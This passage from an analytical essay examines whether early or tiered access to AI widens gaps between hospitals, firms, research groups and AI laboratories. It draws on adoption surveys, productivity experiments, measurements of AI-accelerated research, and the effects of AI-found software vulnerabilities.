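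Telestroke seemed to keep more patients at their local hospitals in northern Germany. Janßen and colleagues found that seven hospitals in a telestroke network transferred 5.9% of their stroke patients, compared with 28.9% at seven hospitals without such support. The supported hospitals gave clot-dissolving drugs to 9.5% of patients with strokes caused by a clot, and the others gave them to none. However, the comparison group had only 90 patients, who were older, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

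Either the hub or the spokes can lose money in a telestroke network. HealthExec's *Study: Telehealth could be 'cost-effective strategy'* describes a US economic model in which a network reduces the hub's stroke admissions by 114 a year and gives each spoke about 16 more. The spokes get all the savings and the hub bears the cost unless they agree to share. *Implementation and Evaluation of an Economic Model for Telestroke* reports that in a French network, 27% of patients moved to the hub and every spoke ran a deficit, ranging from $8,096 to $77,126. A hub has a reason to recommend more transfers if it loses money when patients stay at the spokes, and spokes that run deficits have a reason to leave the network.

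## Which institutions use AI, and what it does for their results

Telestroke spread least among the hospitals with the most to gain from it, and AI is following a similar pattern in US hospitals. National surveys distinguish predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient missing an appointment or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals have used it for decades, and most of it is far simpler than a frontier model. Generative AI produces content such as text, and includes the large language models that suppliers now sell in tiers.

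### Predictive AI in US hospitals

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed an American Hospital Association survey that just over half of general hospitals answered each year. The share with predictive AI connected to their electronic records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

| Hospitals compared | 2023 | 2024 | Gap in points | Ratio |
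|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small | 90% and 53% | 96% and 59% | 37, then 37 | 1.70, then 1.63 |
| Urban and rural | 77% and 48% | 81% and 56% | 29, then 25 | 1.60, then 1.45 |
| Other and critical access | 74% and 46% | 80% and 50% | 28, then 30 | 1.61, then 1.60 |
| In a hospital system and independent | 81% and 31% | 86% and 37% | 50, then 49 | 2.61, then 2.32 |

Most of the gaps held steady, and the one between urban and rural hospitals may have narrowed. But one year is a short period, and some of the hospitals that answered were different each time, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. Large hospitals' use of AI also had almost no room left to grow.

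*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the 2025 survey to compare hospitals that were alike in other recorded ways. Members of hospital systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI, while being in a city made no difference. Hospitals with Epic, the leading electronic records system, were 21 points more likely to use predictive AI than those with other records systems. The fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 points more likely to use it than the rest, the same pattern as with CT scanners and telestroke.

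These adjusted gaps have not obviously grown. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which analyzed 2023 and 2024 data, put the advantage of system members at 27 points and the disadvantage of critical access hospitals at 8. Richwine and colleagues' 2025 estimates are 24 and 8. The two studies define AI slightly differently, so the fall from 27 to 24 is not evidence that independent hospitals are catching up.

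### The faster spread of generative AI

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals used a large language model connected to their records in 2024. The share rose to 61% in 2025. That year, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, whether or not it was connected to their records. The most common tool, used by 73% of hospitals, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes.

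The first hospitals to use generative AI were the usual early adopters of new technology. In 2024, 54% of major teaching hospitals used it, compared with 26% of non-teaching hospitals. Use was also higher at large hospitals than at small ones (42% versus 27%), and at hospitals in a health system than at independent ones (39% versus 16%). It is hard to tell whether these gaps widened in 2025, because Richwine and colleagues report that year's differences only after adjusting for other hospital characteristics.

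The adjusted gaps tend to be smaller for generative AI than for predictive AI. System members' advantage was 16 points for generative AI and 24 for predictive AI. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive AI but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, and the 3-point gap could be due to chance. A plausible reason is that note-taking software needs fewer supporting resources. It can work from a recording of the conversation, whereas a sepsis model needs well-organised patient data.

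Hospitals that used predictive AI were much more likely to use generative AI too. In 2024, 53% of hospitals that used machine learning (models that learn patterns from data) within their records system had generative AI, compared with 4.5% of those with no predictive AI. After adjusting for size, ownership, records system and other characteristics, Everson and colleagues still found that machine-learning users were 26 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI or planning to within a year.

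This pattern is consistent with a self-reinforcing lead, but it would also appear if capable technical departments adopted every new tool early. Hospitals also didn't need predictive AI before they could use generative AI, since 12% of hospitals in 2025 used generative AI without any predictive AI.

Hospitals with at least one AI tool vary in how much they use it, which a count of those hospitals doesn't measure. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with any AI used it for an average of about nine of the 16 purposes listed, and members of hospital systems used it for 1.6 more purposes than otherwise similar independent hospitals. Among users of predictive AI, system members were also 43 percentage points more likely to have developed some of it themselves. That could give them a lasting advantage if their staff learn things from building tools that they wouldn't learn from using purchased ones.

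### Telehealth and AI in the same hospitals

*Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* (Liu, 2026) examined whether hospitals that do more telehealth also use more AI. Liu sorted 6,173 US hospitals into three groups by whether they reported no clinical AI, some, or more than the typical adopter. A hospital's number of video visits predicted its group better than any other characteristic. The predicted chance of being in the top group rose steeply at low numbers of visits and then levelled off.

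Missing answers may exaggerate the link. Of the hospitals, 57% gave no figure for video visits, and Liu counted hospitals that skipped all the AI questions as having no reported AI. A hospital that left most of the survey blank therefore ranked at the bottom on both measures. But the link remains among hospitals that gave a figure for video visits. Liu's counts imply that 51% of those with at least one video visit were in the top AI group, compared with 16% of those with none.

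Telehealth may not be the cause of hospitals' greater use of clinical AI, since money, good data and technical staff help with both, and the study covers a single point in time. The same number of video visits was also associated with a smaller increase in predicted AI use for rural hospitals than for metropolitan ones. A subsidy for video equipment might therefore do little to increase a rural hospital's use of AI.

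Rural hospitals were about as likely as urban ones to report using some clinical AI (45% and 44%), but only 9% of rural hospitals were in the top group, compared with 22% of urban hospitals. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern among countries, where technologies arrived everywhere but some countries used them much less.

### Checking that a tool works locally

A hospital also has to find out whether a tool works on its own patients. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which the same kind of decision-support tool reduced deaths from sepsis in one setting and had no effect in another. They argue for public funding of support networks, including their own programme, but other research also finds that accuracy varies. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown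 and Davis (2025) cite sepsis and readmission models whose accuracy differed between facilities in the same hospital system.

The gap in checking predictive AI tools for accuracy widened between 2023 and 2024. The table uses Chang and colleagues' figures. Its last row is the share of hospitals using predictive AI multiplied by the share of those hospitals that checked most or all of their tools for accuracy.

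| | System members, 2023 | System members, 2024 | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 81% | 86% | 31% | 37% |
| Users that check accuracy | 66% | 76% | 44% | 41% |
| Users that check for bias | 46% | 62% | 30% | 31% |
| All hospitals that use AI and check its accuracy | 53% | 65% | 14% | 15% |

Independent hospitals kept pace with other hospitals in using predictive AI but not in checking it. The gap in the share of hospitals that both used and checked it grew from about 40 percentage points to 50, and the ratio rose from 3.9 to 4.3. The same was true of critical access hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, the share that checked its accuracy stayed at 59%, while the share among other hospitals using it rose from 63% to 74%.

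The change is only suggestive, because it covers one year and the 2024 figure for independent hospitals comes from fewer than 200 AI users. The survey also accepted checks that used data from anywhere in a hospital's system. A central team could test a tool once, and every member hospital could truthfully report a check, even if the tool worked badly on that hospital's own patients.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure an AI tool's accuracy precisely. If a sepsis tool catches 40 of a hospital's 50 cases in a year, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 800 of 1,000, the range is about 77% to 82%. To narrow the range, a small hospital would need many years of data or a partner with similar patients.

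Careful checking can also delay adoption. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with thorough checks on their predictive AI were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already. Some of the first users may therefore have been less careful than later adopters, like the hospitals that implanted defibrillators too eagerly.

### Large and small firms

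In Europe, the gap in AI use between large and small firms has widened in percentage points but narrowed as a ratio. Each year, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees.

| Year | Small firms (10–49 staff) using AI | Medium firms (50–249) | Large firms (250 or more) | Large minus small | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 24.0 points | 4.8 |
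| 2024 | 11.2% | 21.0% | 41.2% | 30.0 points | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 17.0% | 30.4% | 55.0% | 38.0 points | 3.2 |

In 2025, medium firms reached the level of AI use that large firms had in 2023, a lag of two years. Small firms' lag is harder to read from the table, because large firms had already passed 17%, small firms' 2025 level, before the table begins. It can be estimated with the S-shaped curve that Haddock and Begun fitted to the adoption of hospital scanners. On that curve, if the share of firms using AI (P) eventually reaches 100% in every group, ln(P/(1 − P)) should rise in a straight line. It rose by about half a unit a year among both large and small firms. Small firms were 1.85 units behind large firms in 2023 and 1.79 in 2025, which is roughly three and a half years both times.

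*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that smaller firms trailed larger ones in AI adoption in every European country studied between 2021 and 2025. The European figures fit a pattern in which small firms follow large ones at a constant lag. But the gap will not close if adoption among small firms levels off well below 100%.

AI use is still growing quickly, according to the latest national surveys. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of firms using AI in Germany rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share in Finland rose from 38% to 55%, and that 83% of firms with at least 100 employees used AI.

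In Latvia, where AI is less common, 63% of large firms and 15% of small ones used it in 2026. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) also reports that large firms' use of paid cloud computing, an older technology, rose by 3.9 points to 87%, while small firms' use rose by 5.8 points to 46%. The gap in cloud computing had begun to narrow because few large firms were left to adopt it. The gap in AI may also narrow once large firms' use of it is similarly high.

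The most recent US figures look less favourable to small firms because they show a widening gap in AI use, though over only five months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not clearly change among smaller ones. About 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of those with up to four.

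Longer comparisons in the US are difficult because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks about any business function. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that use was similar in all but the largest firms under the old question, but rises more clearly with size under the new one. If the two series were joined, part of the apparent growth in the gap between small and large firms would come from the change in wording.

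Allen also points out that large firms are more likely to answer yes even when their employees use AI at the same rate. If each employee has a 2% chance of using AI at work, a firm of four has an 8% chance of having at least one user, and a firm of 250 has a 99% chance. A survey of executives in November 2025 found similar use of large language models in all but the largest firms, so the gap in chatbot use may be smaller than the gap in AI use generally.

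### Research groups

Eurostat's business survey does not cover universities, so the best evidence on research comes from published papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier.

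Much of this difference could have existed without AI, because productive scientists may be quicker to use it or may have the students and computing power it requires. The study also covers decades of AI methods, most of them unrelated to today's language models.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used signs of AI-written text in preprints to estimate when researchers started using language models, then compared their output before and after. Output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, and the gains were largest for researchers likely to have English as a second language. This could narrow the gap between universities in English-speaking countries and others. But output here is the number of manuscripts, which can rise because researchers write faster, even if they don't discover more.

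### When weaker performers gain most

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker performers catch up comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant read the customer's messages and suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by around 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse.

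The assistant was trained on the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents, so it could suggest their methods to newcomers. Agents who had used it kept some of their improvement when the software was temporarily unavailable, which suggests they had learned from it. Early access to AI can therefore leave an institution with more skilled staff, although staff at institutions that get access later could learn the same way.

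AI also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers at a consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some of 758 consultants had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On tasks that suited the model, the quality of work rose by 43% among consultants who had performed below average beforehand and by 17% among the rest. On a task chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The same model could therefore help or harm, depending on whether users noticed its mistakes.

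### When stronger performers gain most

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern among small businesses. Some of the 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in the study, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, while those that were doing badly did about 8% worse.

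If a business earning 200 gained 15% and one earning 100 lost 8%, they would end at 230 and 92, and the ratio between them would rise from 2 to 2.5. The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs had the same model, asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The weaker entrepreneurs lacked the judgement to use the advice well, and better access to AI would not have given it to them.

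The experiment lasted only a few months, so it could detect a jump in inequality but not whether the stronger businesses' lead kept growing. The results for each half are also less certain than the difference between them.

The conflicting results may be due to differences between customer support and running a business. A support agent handles many similar problems, and the company's records contain good answers to most of them. An entrepreneur gets general advice about a particular shop and may not learn for months whether it was right. If so, AI should narrow gaps in routine work, such as drafting notes, and may widen them in decisions such as which services a hospital should offer.

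### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI as a check on decisions by doctors and clinical officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the trial, which covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had the tool and others did not. It ran in the background on OpenAI's GPT-4o and interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake, leaving every decision to the clinician.

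Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patient outcomes did not clearly differ. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a large study can miss a benefit to the few who are seriously ill.

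The trial shows that a clinic far from any teaching hospital can benefit from a general-purpose model, but that this can take a lot of work. Penda already had electronic records, designed the tool around its clinicians' routine and coached them to act on the tool's warnings. OpenAI helped to run the study, so independent trials would be valuable. Such evidence is scarce for the rural United States. Brown and Davis searched for research on AI in rural US health care up to April 2025 and found 26 studies. Few of these had put a tool to use, and none tested generative AI.

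### From workers to institutions

AI can narrow the gap between colleagues while widening the gap between their employer and another firm. Suppose two firms each have equal numbers of weak agents, who resolve two problems an hour, and strong agents, who resolve four, so both firms average three. The first firm introduces an AI assistant that makes its weak agents 30% faster and leaves the strong ones unchanged. Its weak agents now resolve 2.6 problems an hour, which is closer to the strong agents' four, and its average rises to 3.3 while the second firm's stays at three.

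If the second firm then gets the same assistant and the same benefit, the gap closes again. A firm with mostly weak agents would gain more than one with mostly strong agents, and could catch up. But the benefit has to carry over to the weaker firm, and a firm without good agents has no record of good work to train an assistant on. The Kenyan entrepreneurs ran separate businesses, so they are a closer comparison to institutions than support agents at one company are, although a one-person shop is very different from a hospital.

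Comparisons of real institutions still mostly show correlations. Colajanni found that AI use in Europe was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Productive firms have more money and better data to use AI with, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### What a better model is worth

All these experiments compared using AI with not using it, but most institutions outside the top tier have some AI, just not the best version. To find out how much this hurts their results, researchers have to give similar people models of different quality.

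In one of two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2024). For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for quality. The increase in speed was four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones. Institutions that are unlikely to have access to a higher tier may therefore, by using it, gain the most.

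In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks from their own fields using one of 13 models. Each year of progress in models cut the time a task took by 8%. At that rate, an institution two months behind would take about 1.4% longer over the same work, and one eight months behind about 6% longer. These percentages would stay the same as long as the lag and the pace of progress did. If the yearly reduction doubled to 16%, a two-month lag would add about 3% to the time.

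For everyday professional work, these disadvantages are small compared with the difference between using AI well and not using it. They would matter more for tasks that require a minimum level of capability. A model that finds nine-tenths of the steps needed to break into a network may be useless to an attacker, while the next version may succeed. An average over office tasks also doesn't measure the effect of a supplier blocking some functions completely.

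Merali's participants worked alone on short tasks, and improvements were smaller when the model had to use tools over several steps. Models have since become much better at that kind of work, so the benefit of using a newer model may have grown. The experiments on workers and businesses used even older models. The customer-support assistant was based on GPT-3, and the consultants and Kenyan entrepreneurs used GPT-4. A current model might help weak performers more because it needs less guidance, or help strong performers more because they can give it larger projects.

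### The missing long-term studies

To test for compounding, researchers would have to follow institutions for several years after they gained access to different models, and measure both their AI use and their results. US hospitals would be good candidates because an annual survey records which of them use AI, and Medicare records what happens to their patients. But the survey covers only broad types of AI, such as large language models, so a hospital with a two-year-old model gives the same answer as one with early access to the newest.

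Researchers would therefore need suppliers' records of which hospital got which model and when. A hospital system could also run its own test by introducing a new model at its hospitals in random order, then giving them all the same version and tracking which improved faster over the next few years.

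## Feedback specific to AI: research automation and cyber defence

An AI laboratory can use a new model to help build a better one, whereas a hospital that gets the model early can use it for tasks such as drafting notes or checking scans, but not for building a better model. If a laboratory's strongest internal model speeds up work on the next one, the next one arrives sooner and helps with the one after that. Jeremy Howard's complaint about Fable 5 concerned this feedback loop.

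### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, chat messages and documents and grouped them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did.

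Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, but did none of the measured work without people. The steep rise may exaggerate the change, because a modest improvement can shift Claude from collaborating to leading on many tasks at once. Claude also graded how Anthropic, its developer, used it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for outside evaluators to work inside the company and monitor such figures.

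Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal, and people still decide which problems matter and which results to trust. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up code that trains a small AI system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

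### From more work to faster progress

If AI does a quarter of the research, the research does not necessarily go a quarter faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other laboratories' models.

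Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, some of a leader's know-how would help its rivals as soon as they learned it, and secrecy helps preserve the lead.

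Doubling the pace takes far more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Models improve because laboratories train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
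2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling it without extra computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for the autumn of 2026 is ten times.

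Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would be enough to double overall progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied it would take about a fortyfold speed-up. These guesses are so far apart that nobody can yet say how much a better model speeds up work on the next one.

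For the loop to accelerate, each model must also add more research labour than the last, by enough to outweigh the diminishing returns. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence for this has strengthened, because better models have added more labour than Davidson expected. But Davidson thinks the question "could still go either way".

### Chips, experiments and review

A shortage of computing power may limit the feedback loop before a shortage of ideas does. Davidson reads METR's result as evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. The result leaves open a milder view, that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident that there would be none, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible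 bottlenecks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that makes the trade-off explicit:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips for experiments stays the same, and ten times as fast if it also grows tenfold. A laboratory whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy more chips for them. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased its chips in proportion to its researchers' productivity, AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but that does not rule out growth in the chips used for experiments.

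A rival can buy chips without first having the best model, so if chips explain most of the acceleration, a well-funded latecomer can catch up. But if the leader buys its chips with income from its better model, those purchases are part of the feedback loop.

Human attention is also scarce, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Its engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that this need not mean research is eight times as fast. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant would only double the number of projects finished. Some of the extra code must then be work that nobody would previously have thought worth the effort.

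### OpenAI's faster-falling loss

OpenAI's data also show a recent acceleration, though its cause is less clear. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), plots the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

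Either AI-assisted research or a delayed increase in scale could have caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also points out that the sample of code was small.

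Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no break matching the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

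### Whether the leading laboratory pulls away

Research automation could speed up every laboratory without widening the gaps between them. A lead compounds only if the leader gains more from its internal model than its rivals gain from theirs.

The record so far shows a trailing lab catching up. In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the capability scores of OpenAI and Anthropic separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, METR has credited AI assistance with progress that had another cause.

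OpenAI's early lead did not protect it, but this is weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it seems. In 2024, AI agents were too limited to do much research, so they could do little to extend OpenAI's lead. A laboratory that leads in 2027 may be harder to catch. The data points are also few and noisy.

### The gap between internal and released models

Customers could fall further behind the laboratories even if the laboratories stay level with one another. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives two main reasons. One is that the same delay leaves customers further behind when progress speeds up. If customers always trail a laboratory's staff by three months and progress doubles in speed, those three months contain what used to be six months of improvement. If the delay also grows to six months, customers are missing a year's worth at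 the old pace.

Patel expects the delay to grow because releasing a model takes work that doesn't improve the next one. A company has to build misuse filters, agree terms with cloud providers, deal with lawyers and train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. It may also fear a public or government reaction if each release threatens more jobs. Patel also expects the reward for releasing to shrink, since a company would earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models for a little longer.

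That last step is open to doubt. Dean Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first months on sale counts against it, and a chip shortage would strengthen his argument, because laboratories need income to buy chips. The waits in 2026 also did not lengthen steadily. But the internal gap already affects what outsiders can see. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

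A growing gap between AI companies' internal models and their released ones would separate those companies from everyone else, but it would not by itself separate a rich hospital from a poor one. Neither hospital has the internal model, and neither one's growth contributes to the feedback loop in AI research. Both follow a faster-moving frontier, but in Skinner and Staiger's model this does not increase the number of years a hospital lags behind it. The two hospitals move apart only if one gets the released model earlier or puts it to use faster.

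University groups that study how to train AI are more exposed, because they do compete with the laboratories. Releasing a model publicly might not help them much. Patel wants public release to be a condition of using a model to build its successor, but accepts that the released version might refuse to do frontier AI research. These groups would then have the model but couldn't use it to speed up work in their own field.

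### Finding and fixing flaws first

Early access works differently in cybersecurity because much of the benefit can spread to institutions that never had the model. *When AI builds itself* reports that Project Glasswing, in its first weeks, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities. That figure counts vulnerabilities found rather than repaired, and Anthropic acknowledges that repairing them quickly enough had become the harder part.

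When partners repair software that many institutions use, those institutions benefit too. Anthropic chose partners with this in mind and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. A clinic with no security staff could benefit from these efforts without applying for anything.

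On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, which pools reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates fixes across critical infrastructure (Stanciuc, *Gold Eagle*, 2026). Security professionals quoted in Muncaster's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026) doubted that this would relieve the worst shortage. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, pointed out that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance time that fixes require. Federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws on a government list of more than 1,600 that attackers had exploited. Most of these critics work for companies that sell security services, but the missed deadlines support their doubts.

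Publishing a security patch can make an institution that is slow to install it less safe for a while, because attackers can compare the old software with the new, work out what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Suppose AI cuts the time they need to do this from 30 days to five, and the number of serious patches a hospital must install rises from 20 a year to 60.

| | Hospital that installs repairs in 3 days | Hospital that installs repairs in 45 days |
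|---|---|---|
| Days exposed per repair, before | 0 | 15 |
| Days exposed per repair, after | 0 | 40 |
| Total exposure a year, before | 0 | 300 flaw-days |
| Total exposure a year, after | 0 | 2,400 flaw-days |

(A flaw-day is one day on which attackers can exploit one known flaw. The figures are invented.)

The slow hospital's exposure grows eightfold even though it receives every repair on the same day as the fast one. Because they have equal access to the repairs, the gap comes entirely from how quickly each hospital installs them. The slow hospital may still be better off than if nobody had looked for the flaws, since attackers with AI might have found them before a repair existed. The problem does not arise with software that its maker hosts and updates for every customer, and it is worse for hospitals with old equipment that they cannot easily take out of service.

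Attacks rose in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI.

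Neither country's figures show that tiered access caused the attacks. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and the figures do not compare institutions that had early access with those that did not. The agency also said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that many victims needed staff and routine maintenance more than access to Mythos.

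A lead in security could compound if a successful attack used up the money and staff that a hospital needed for its next round of repairs. Glasswing's partners have also kept their membership from one model to the next, receiving Mythos 5 as well as its predecessor. But Anthropic widened the programme within months, and the partners' repairs reduce the risk for outsiders too. There is no record of how often similar institutions suffer breaches, or how long they take to install repairs, before and after some of them get early access.

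### What early users learn

Institutions can also build up data, skills and custom tools by using AI. These advantages seem less likely to compound, because each new model may make part of what an institution learned useless. For example, a team might spend months writing instructions to stop a model from making a particular mistake, but those instructions no longer help once a new model doesn't make it.

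Models have recently improved fast enough for this to matter. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions at Anthropic on the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by Claude. An employee who had become skilled at correcting failed sessions by November had far fewer to correct by May.

Suppose an early user starts 10 units of know-how ahead of a latecomer, each learns another 10 units between model releases, and each release makes half of everyone's know-how obsolete. The early user's lead shrinks to 5 units after one release and 2.5 after two. To keep the lead at 10, the early user would have to use its existing know-how to learn 10 more units than the latecomer before each release. If only a fifth became obsolete each time, 2.5 more units would be enough.

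Nobody has measured how quickly experienced users lose their advantage over new ones. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated from freelance job postings that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. Practice could have caused the rise, but so could better models or the arrival of new users with more valuable work. To isolate learning, researchers would have to give experienced and new users the same new model on the same day, set them identical tasks and measure how quickly the difference in their results disappeared.

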